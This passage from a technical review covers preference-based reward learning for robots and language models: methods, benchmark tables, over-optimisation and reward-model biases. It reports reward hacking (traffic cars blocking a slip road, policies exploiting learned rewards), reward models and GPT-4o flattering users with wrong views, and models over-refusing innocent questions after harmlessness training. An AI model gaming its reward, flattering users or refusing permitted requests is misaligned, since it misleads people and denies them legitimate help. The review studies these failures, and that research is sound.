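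Like LiRE, IMPEC ranks trajectories in a list and derives extra comparisons from it. It requests feedback on the trajectory whose position in the list would be most informative about the reward. In a test with 25 runs, IMPEC's final policy failed twice and a policy trained on random comparisons failed six times. A difference that large could easily arise by chance, with a probability of about 8%. Choosing informative pairs without building a list also led to six failures. On the task with lava to avoid, the ordinary method sometimes failed even with 900 comparisons, and needed 1,500 to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300 answers. These are simple tasks with few labelling errors, so the result may not carry over to robots with many joints.

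Ellis and colleagues, who choose questions by their effect on behaviour, used EPIC as one of three measures of how closely two candidate rewards agree. In a feeding task, they learned a reward from scripted answers about one model of robot arm and used it for another. With each measure, their method learned rewards that suited the second arm better than those learned from questions chosen for information gain. The task had a simple reward, the distance to a spoon position. The program started with that form and had to learn only the position.

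### Reasons for a choice

Removing distractors works when a designer knows which inputs are irrelevant. Otherwise, labellers can help by giving reasons for their choices. Hwang and colleagues tested this on tasks where a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, they kept the larger cube the same colour throughout training, then swapped the colours.

For picking up a cube, a standard reward model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54%. Training on a second task in which the larger cube had the other colour raised this to 60%, and adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 82%. When the reward model learned from images, accuracy fell further, from 83% to 17%, far below chance, because the model chose by colour, which now indicated the wrong cube. Training with reasons on four tasks raised it to 96%.

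Labellers wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy after the swap was still 78%. With reasons for all of them, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy to 91%, while methods that didn't use reasons in this way barely improved.

Policies trained on these rewards also did better after the swap. However, programs supplied all the choices and reasons, and every reason in the cube tasks was correct.

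### Keeping the policy near the data

The damage happens when a policy leaves familiar behaviour, so Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for leaving. They subtracted their classifier's estimate of the distribution shift from the learned reward, trying four penalty weights. None of the weights helped, and the policies got worse. The classifier stayed fixed while the policy learned, so the policy could exploit the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's.

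This result counts against only one kind of penalty. Offline algorithms that keep to the behaviour in their recordings can perform well even with a wrong reward, provided the recordings are favourable. However, a policy confined to recorded behaviour can't improve much on it.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a different kind of caution: choose the option with the best worst-case score across all the rewards that fit the feedback equally well. In the feeding example, both $x$ and $-|x|$ fit comparisons made in front of the face. Stopping at the mouth scores 0 under both. Moving 10 centimetres behind it scores 10 under one and −10 under the other, so the cautious choice is to stop at the mouth. So far, their algorithm only handles judging which of two policies is better.

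### Repairing a hand-written reward

A designer who already has a rough reward formula can use comparisons to correct it instead of learning everything from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this with a method called PBRR, which adds a learned correction $g$ to the designer's formula:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{designer}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In one of PBRR's test problems, a program controls self-driving cars on a motorway, and the formula rewards high average speed. The trained cars block a slip road so that other vehicles can't join and slow the traffic. PBRR has a labeller compare trajectories from this policy with trajectories from a reference policy, which here imitates a few human drivers.

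Suppose the formula gives 10 points to blocking the road and 8 to the reference policy, and the labeller prefers the reference. The program could fix the ranking by adding points to the reference trajectory or subtracting points from the blocking one. PBRR favours subtracting, because harmful errors in hand-written rewards are usually overestimates, and because adding points would also reward the reference policy's mediocre actions. When the formula already ranks a pair correctly, training discourages any correction.

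PBRR also learned a lockdown policy for a pandemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a small gardening task. A script answered the comparisons in every case. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and penalising the policy for departing from the reference. PBRR significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round of training on every task except traffic, where it matched or beat them.

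The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards, as McKinney and colleagues recommend. Results were reliable across different random starting points. Training for longer than they had during the repair gave equal or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made the policy worse on the insulin task.

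## From simulation to physical robots

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking anything, and the program can read its exact state and reward at every step. A physical robot learns in real time, and a bad trial can damage it. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues trained drone policies for 30 million simulated steps. Their real drone receives 50 commands per second, so the same number of steps would take about 167 hours of flying, with many crashes.

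A real robot arm usually has to locate objects through cameras, and the arm can block their view. The true reward is unknown, so researchers count successes or ask someone to judge videos of the result.

Researchers deal with these problems in three ways. They train the reward and the policy in simulation and move the policy to the robot, learn the reward from recordings of the real robot, or have people intervene while the real robot learns.

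### Training a drone in simulation

Merk and colleagues taught a drone the powerloop, a continuous vertical loop. Their method, REC, changes how the reward model predicts choices. Five networks score every step of a clip. The program adds up their average scores to get the clip's total $\mu$, and uses their disagreement to calculate an uncertainty $s$ for that total. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

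$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = F\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $F$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the first clip leads by 2 points and both uncertainties are 1, the probability is 0.92. If both uncertainties are 4, it falls to 0.64.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. For 64 equally uncertain steps, this makes the total 8 times as uncertain as one step. If the networks made the same error at every step, the total would be 64 times as uncertain, so REC may underestimate the uncertainty.

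Like RUNE, REC gives the policy a bonus where the networks disagree. Before each refit, the program tests the networks on the newest answers and resets the worst one to random weights. The table shows the best scores in simulation, averaged over three runs with 1,000 answers from a scripted teacher.

| Training | Score | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 | ±191 |
| Standard Preference PPO | 239 | ±158 |
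| With the new choice formula | 281 | ±187 |
| With the formula and the bonus | 154 | ±174 |
| Full REC, including restarts | 382 | ±81 |

REC reached 88.4% of the score from the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for standard Preference PPO. Merk and colleagues credit most of the gain to the formula and the bonus. That fits their results on the simulated Walker, but on the drone the score fell when they added the bonus and rose sharply only with the restarts. Three runs with so much variation are too few to show which part matters most. The scripted teacher also used the hand-written reward, so these scores measure how well each method recovered that reward.

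One person then answered 1,000 queries in place of the script. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the person agreed with the hand-written reward on 60.7% of pairs; guessing would give 50%. The hand-written formula rewards speed around a circle and penalises sideways drift and jerky commands. Merk and colleagues argue that it doesn't capture smoothness, timing or visual impression. But the labeller may also have been inconsistent, and the program favoured pairs on which its networks disagreed, which were probably harder to judge. One labeller and one formula are too few to establish how often hand-written rewards match human judgement in general.

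The researchers then flew the policies on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. All four policies completed continuous powerloops. One had been trained on the hand-written reward, one with standard Preference PPO, and two with REC, using scripted answers for one and human answers for the other. The flights therefore show that such policies can transfer to a real drone, but not that REC is necessary. The researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight using only human answers, as they had written no reward for it.

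Merk and colleagues warn that labellers can't see thrust or energy use. The hand-written reward protects the hardware by penalising jerky commands. Labellers can't reliably replace that penalty, so a policy trained on their choices could look graceful while straining the motors.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation with PrefO2O, their method for reusing answers from old tasks, and then moved them to a real arm. The arm stacked a cube in 7 of 10 attempts and put an object in a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an earlier transfer method. Both projects moved only the policy to the real robot, so neither tested the learned reward there.

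### Learning from videos of a real arm

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, learned rewards from videos of a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to put toast on a plate. In one attempt it might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use a spatula but drop the toast. People find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, so in Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) they judge one quality at a time.

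Labellers watched two complete attempts side by side. For the toast task, they wrote their own list of qualities, such as speed, hygiene and neat plating, and chose the better attempt on each. They made more than 1,400 judgements on 295 pairs, under 41 labels. For the other three real tasks, the researchers fixed the qualities in advance.

FPL fits one vision-language model to all the judgements. The model receives the name of a quality $l$ and images from two cameras. It scores each moment using the images up to that point, $o_{1:t}$, and the program adds up the scores:

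$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_t g(o_{1:t}, l)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to each quality separately. Because the model takes the quality as text input, it can treat labels such as "fast" and "speed" as related.

The policy starts from a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into arm movements. The program uses this reward to score every recorded attempt, then rescales the scores for each quality to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It writes these scores into the instruction and trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, rather than to maximise the reward directly. A user can then ask for high scores. For example, to send a cube to the orange bowl, the user writes 2.0 for that bowl and negative scores for the other two. The robot runs the new policy, people judge the new attempts, and the process repeats.

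The table shows success rates from about 20 trials per task.

| Training | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also copying successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall choice per pair | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

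The version with overall choices used roughly as many judgements as FPL, so extra labels don't explain the gap. The cube task favours FPL because an overall preference can't indicate which bowl the user wants this time, but even without that task, FPL averages 73% and the next-best method 40%.

In simulation, how the policy used the reward mattered more than how people gave their feedback. When a robot had to put two objects into containers in the right order, FPL succeeded 84% of the time. The success rate was 79% when people gave overall choices and the policy had the same kind of training, but only 18% when FPL's reward was used with a form of advantage-weighted regression.

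FPL can also combine behaviours. In the recordings for another simulated task, a nut went quickly onto a left peg but only slowly onto a right one. When instructed to place the nut quickly on the right peg, the robot took 253 steps on average, compared with about 390 for policies trained on overall choices.

Labellers gave each judgement about 1.85 times as fast as an overall choice, because they made several judgements after watching the videos once. At that rate, five judgements on a pair still take about 2.7 times as long as one overall choice.

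### Treating a takeover as a preference

People can also correct a real robot as it learns. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a robot arm practise and takes control with a hand-held device when the arm does something wrong. The program records the person's action $a_p$ and the action $a_w$ that the policy was about to take, and treats $a_p$ as preferred to $a_w$.

OHP-RL doesn't fit a reward model to these comparisons. It uses them to adjust the policy directly, by minimising

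$$\beta(s)\left(\lVert a - a_p \rVert - \lVert a - a_w \rVert\right)$$

where $a$ is the policy's current action. This moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly it does so. In states where the person took over, the program trains $\beta$ towards

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s, a_p) - Q(s, a))}}$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate. If the critic gives the person's action 0.9 and the policy's action 0.2, the target is 0.67. If the policy catches up, the target falls to 0.5. In states from ordinary practice, training pushes $\beta$ towards zero, so a correction near a hazard has less influence elsewhere.

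The robot also needs a task reward, which comes from an image classifier that outputs 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A few successful demonstrations help the robot start learning. The table compares how often the trained robots succeed without human help. HIL-SERL uses takeovers mainly as extra data for the critic, SILRI partly imitates them, and HG-DAgger relies on imitation alone.

| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
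|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Without reinforcement learning on the task reward, OHP-RL's success rate at pressing the bell fell to 34%. Human takeovers therefore supplement the task reward but can't replace it here.

Mo and colleagues also tested less helpful corrections, in which the person moved the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal. On the sandbag task, SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. This supports treating a takeover as evidence that one action was better than another, rather than as a perfect demonstration. But the person still has to steer the arm in real time, which requires more skill than comparing two videos.

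### Reward models for many tasks and robots

These methods need new human input for each task. A general-purpose reward model instead takes a video and a written instruction and scores how well the robot is doing. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods for evaluating robots with large pretrained models. One is *RoboReward* (2026), which scores complete attempts. The paper also tests 22 vision-language models as general-purpose reward models.

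*Robometer* learned from more than a million trajectories by 21 kinds of robot and by people. It needed no new human answers for its comparisons because it paired successful attempts with failed ones, videos that matched an instruction with videos that didn't, and normal videos with partly reversed ones.

The researchers used Robometer's scores to improve a pretrained policy on a real robot arm. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while RoboReward's scores raised it to 55%. RoboReward often assigned the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The learning algorithm steered an already capable policy, which probably limited how far the robot could exploit errors in either reward.

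Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, some of which show failures or lost progress. The table compares two specialised reward models with general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which received each video's frames in order. It also includes a simple clock as a baseline. The first two columns are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Evaluator | Score against elapsed time | Final score against completion | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
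|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | – |

Researchers often test an evaluator by checking that its scores rise over time in successful videos, but a score that only measured elapsed time would pass perfectly. The best evaluators rank finished attempts well enough to select good ones, but they miss most moments when the robot loses progress. Misplaced objects are especially hard to detect because the robot's movement resembles success. None of the evaluators could indicate when the camera didn't show enough to judge.

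A policy trained on such scores may exploit their errors. Liang and colleagues cite *CriticHack*, a 2026 study in which training against a fixed reward could increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

### Moving the reward to a new camera, robot or physics

A reward should stay the same when only the camera moves. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer to simulated tasks and measured its error in estimating progress on a scale from 0 to 1. For pushing a cube, ordinary fine-tuning gave an error of 0.07 from familiar camera directions and 0.16 from directions far from those. With a second camera and information about both cameras' positions, the errors were 0.03 and 0.04. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), showing the same simulated attempt from a second camera changed the new method's reward by 3.2% and an older method's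 by 18.5%. These results don't measure the quality of policies trained on the scores.

A reward that scores attempts correctly in a new scene may still not produce a policy that succeeds there. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compared several rewards on a successful attempt in an unfamiliar setting. One learned reward became meaningless, while a rule-based reward and a reward from a learned simulator both worked well. But only the policy trained with the learned simulator completed the task in that setting.

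Transfer between robots is harder because their joints, contacts and possible actions differ, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) explains. Robometer provides the strongest evidence that a reward can be reused on a different robot. Without further reward training, its scores were used to train policies for a real arm that was absent from its data. On two tasks, the success rate averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative. The alternatives included rewarding only success. PrefO2O's transfer between simulated arms is weaker evidence because it kept adjusting the reward on the new arm.

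None of these studies freezes a reward learned from people's choices, changes only the physics, and trains a new policy. A researcher could do this by adding weight to a robot arm or changing a table's friction, then comparing the new policy with one trained on new human feedback. The outcome may depend on what the reward model has learned. If it scores whether a cup stays upright, the score should still be valid for a heavier cup. If people judged by regret, the model may instead have learned which actions were best for the old cup, and would keep rewarding a lift that is now too weak.

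## What control benchmarks show about aligning language models

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, and researchers now train chatbots with a close descendant of it. The problems found with robots may therefore also appear in chatbots. But a language model produces text instead of moving joints, and nobody has written down a reward function for a good answer. These differences are large enough that each problem needs separate evidence in chatbots.

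### From robots to chatbots

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's use in language models to a 2019 paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which already used a learned reward model and measured how much training had changed the language model. Researchers then applied the method to summarising text and to answering questions with a web browser. In 2022, InstructGPT extended it to written instructions of all kinds. ChatGPT's developers said they used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slightly different data collection.

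InstructGPT started from a model that had learned to predict the next word of web text. Its training then had three stages:

1. The model imitated about 10,000 examples of good answers, most of them written by people.
2. People compared answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from their choices on 33,000 prompts.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to score highly on the reward model, using 31,000 prompts.

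The second stage is almost unchanged from 2017, and most of the differences are elsewhere. People still choose between options, the Bradley–Terry formula still turns scores into probabilities, and the loss is still cross-entropy.

| | Simulated robots, 2017 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Clips of one to two seconds | Whole answers to one prompt |
| What the reward model scores | Every step | The whole answer, once |
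| Starting policy | A random network | A pretrained language model |
| Pull towards the starting policy | None | A penalty for moving away |
| Human labels | Collected throughout training | Mostly collected beforehand, sometimes in rounds |
| Final test | The benchmark's true reward | Human or AI judges, and questions with known answers |

A random robot policy contains nothing worth keeping, but a pretrained language model already writes fluent text. Training therefore maximises

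$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely that policy is to give the answer than the old one. If every answer has become ten times as likely, the divergence is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.12 points.

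Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) drops the separate reward model, much as contrastive preference learning does for robots. It treats $\beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ as the reward and fits the policy directly to people's choices. By 2026, learning from preferences was one of several training stages. Developers also train models with rewards that can again be written down explicitly, but only on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

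### Over-optimisation

Tien and colleagues' robots scored highly on learned rewards while failing their tasks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. Like a scripted teacher, it supplied both the labels and the final score. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the comparisons it labelled.

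They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

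Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted little better than chance. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

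Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the gold scores, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit.

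In their experiments, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, even after added noise changed a third of the labels. This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.5 to 3.6, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fits almost as well, and under that formula the next equal gain would take 150 million.

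Neither study used human judges, and Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy, but there is some evidence from human comparisons. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy with one reward model, and its improvements on that model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes.

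A newer example of such a failure appears in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), where language models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a separate reward model gave them negative ones. The problem didn't arise on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing was correct. Similarly, the spoon-feeding robot's reward was correct for positions in front of the mouth but wrong for those behind it.

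### Length, confidence and agreement

Reward models for text also rely on cues that only correlate with quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184), and a padded version of the correct answer (477). Padding doesn't change whether an answer is correct, so it shouldn't affect how often a model scores the correct answer above the wrong one.

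Answer length affected all five reward models. The oldest performed at chance on answers of normal length but favoured padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" also reduced accuracy, by an average of 22.6%.

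Fein and colleagues then took questions that each reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models now favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. GPT-4o, a deployed chatbot, showed this kind of flattery after its April 2025 update, when it responded to a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet by calling this "incredibly powerful".

To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal representations of padded answers and of concise ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each representation $h$:

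$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction weakened the length bias and barely changed general accuracy. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same correction failed for agreement with users, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm.

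Removing irrelevant inputs had similarly mixed results in the robot experiments, helping on Reacher but not on Feeding. Fein and colleagues tested only reward models, so their percentages don't show how much of each bias a trained chatbot would acquire.

### Fresh labels

Christiano and colleagues' robots did badly when all the labels came at the start, while Tien and colleagues saw little benefit from adding new ones. For language models, Gao and colleagues calculated what retraining the reward model should achieve. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, the final gold score rises by

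$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 2$, four rounds add 0.69 points and eight rounds add 1.04. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf and Kirk, 2025) later found the same general pattern in experiments. Over-optimisation tended to fall from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains shrank.

Other studies vary the training answers rather than the human labels. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Tang and colleagues (2024) found that training on the policy's own latest answers gave higher win rates than training on a fixed set. Policies trained on the fixed set were better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a model's own answers help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference in creative writing.

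*CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite result. DPO on a fixed set rose about 0.6 above the baseline, while DPO on newly generated answers stayed within 0.2 of it. The same fixed reward model labelled the answers in both cases, so the policy trained on new answers could keep producing ones that the model overrated. New human labels could have corrected those errors.

### Accuracy and final behaviour

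On Reacher, a highly accurate reward model produced a policy that rarely succeeded. Language models show a milder version of this gap between accuracy and performance. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four. They gave it to 113 reward models and then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on other tests. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87.

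The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

Performance dropped significantly when the reward model's base model and the policy had different training histories, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. McKinney and colleagues found a related problem with robots, where a reward that worked for the policy it was trained alongside often failed to train a new one.

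Best-of-16 sampling chooses among answers the original model already gives, so the reward model scores little unfamiliar text. PPO changes the answers the model gives, so the reward model may score more of it. The KL penalty and the pretrained starting point probably explain why the PPO policies didn't collapse as the Reacher policy did.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce stronger language models. According to Malik and colleagues, that paper found that the spread of a reward model's scores also matters. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but scores them all between 1.00 and 1.01, improving the policy can raise its reward only slightly.

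### The assumed choice model

For robot clips, it matters whether people judge by partial return or by regret. For whole answers to a single prompt, the two models make the same predictions. Both answers start from the same prompt $x$, so the value of the best possible answer cancels:

$$\left[V^*(x) - r(x, y_1)\right] - \left[V^*(x) - r(x, y_2)\right] = r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)$$

For the same reason, mistaking an advantage for a reward is harmless here, because it only shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. The distinction can matter again when a reward model scores individual words or turns of a conversation.

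The assumption that each answer has a single score causes more trouble. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's choices can form a cycle and that different labellers want different things. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best Bradley–Terry fit rates all three answers equally.

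Pairwise choices can also hide how people differ. If half the labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. When each person compares only one pair, the data can't distinguish these two populations, even though nobody in the first ranks B first. Rankings of all three answers would reveal the difference.

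These are theoretical results. There seems to be no language-model counterpart to Knox and colleagues' delivery-van experiment.

### Are control tasks good test beds?

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) argue for testing preference optimization methods on simulated robots before language models. Experiments with language models are expensive and noisy, and it is hard to judge which of two answers is better. A simulated robot has a true reward that measures success exactly. They could therefore train 25 robots for every combination of method and dataset.

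The main task imitates the fine-tuning of a language model. An Ant that already walks well has to learn to walk without using one of its legs. Failures are easy to see in the scores. With no added labelling errors, a method called SimPO scored 3,683 points, compared with 3,900 for the policy it was meant to match. With 30% of the labels reversed, its score fell to −3,828.

The main objection is that the benchmarks leave out what makes alignment difficult. The goal is usually a short formula that the experiment's designers already know, so the experiment can test whether a method recovers the formula but not whether the formula was worth pursuing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, because researchers can't use a gold model to detect a mismatch between people's labels and what those people want.

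Labellers can also see nearly everything that matters about a running Hopper, whereas someone comparing two pieces of medical advice may not be able to tell which is true. Human labellers can still be misled in control tasks, as in Gao and colleagues' robotics example of a gripper that only appeared to grasp an object. B-Pref's scripted teachers make mistakes, but a policy cannot learn to mislead them by exploiting the camera angle.

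Labellers in control tasks also rarely disagree about what a good run looks like, while chatbot users may disagree about politics or tone. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) notes that a robot's speed conflicts directly with avoiding collisions, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness in a chatbot partly go together. A language model trained only to be helpful still beat its starting version on harmlessness 60.7% of the time. A method tuned to the robot's conflict may therefore solve the wrong problem for a chatbot.

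### Do rankings carry over?

If control tasks are good test beds, methods that do well on them should also do well on language models. No published study appears to have tested this systematically. The closest evidence comes from Alfano and colleagues, who used seven methods in both settings. All seven train the policy directly on choices, so the comparison doesn't cover methods with a separate reward model.

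TA-MPO, the paper's own method, begins by imitating the preferred examples and gradually switches to comparing them with the rejected ones. Its three versions switch at different speeds, and the third switches latest. The language-model columns show averages over three combinations of model and dataset. An AI judge compares each answer with GPT-4's, and the last column corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

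| Method | Ant, no added errors | Ant, 30% of labels reversed | Language-model win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 3,683 | −3,828 | 29.3% | 24.0% |
| TA-MPO, version 2 | 3,625 | 1,988 | 32.6% | 26.8% |
| TA-MPO, version 1 | 3,577 | 1,971 | 35.1% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 3,528 | 1,519 | 33.8% | 31.1% |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,000 | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| TA-MPO, version 3 | 3,352 | 1,923 | 38.8% | 31.2% |
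| ORPO | 3,087 | 1,953 | 27.9% | 22.3% |

The rank correlation between either Ant column and the uncorrected win rates is zero. By win rate, the three versions of TA-MPO rank in the reverse of their Ant order. Seven methods, three of them closely related, are too few to show that robot results never predict language-model results. Alfano and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on the Ant but used largely fixed settings for the language models, so some of the differences may come from tuning.

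The paper concludes that the lessons from the robots carry over to language models, because TA-MPO, which was designed using those lessons, had the highest win rates. However, version 3's lead over DPO disappears after the correction for length. Combining SimPO with imitation, another of the lessons, raised the language model's win rate from 27.5% to 35.1% on one dataset and made no difference on another.

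There are also methods that did well on robots but badly on language models. A language model trained with RLSF, a method designed for continuous control, beat the starting model on helpfulness 60.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary PPO. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* attributes this to RLSF estimating a cost for every state, when a language model receives one judgement for a whole answer.

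Alfano and colleagues also used a program to search for new training objectives on the Ant. The best one scored 3,931 with no added errors and 3,417 with 30% of the labels reversed, well ahead of every existing method. The most flexible of these objectives performed poorly on language models. It kept pushing the policy towards the preferred example long after that example had become the more likely one. Alfano and colleagues suspect that this is safe for the Ant because the recordings cover most of what it can do. A preference dataset covers only a tiny part of what a language model can write, so the same training can lead the model to produce kinds of text that nobody has compared.
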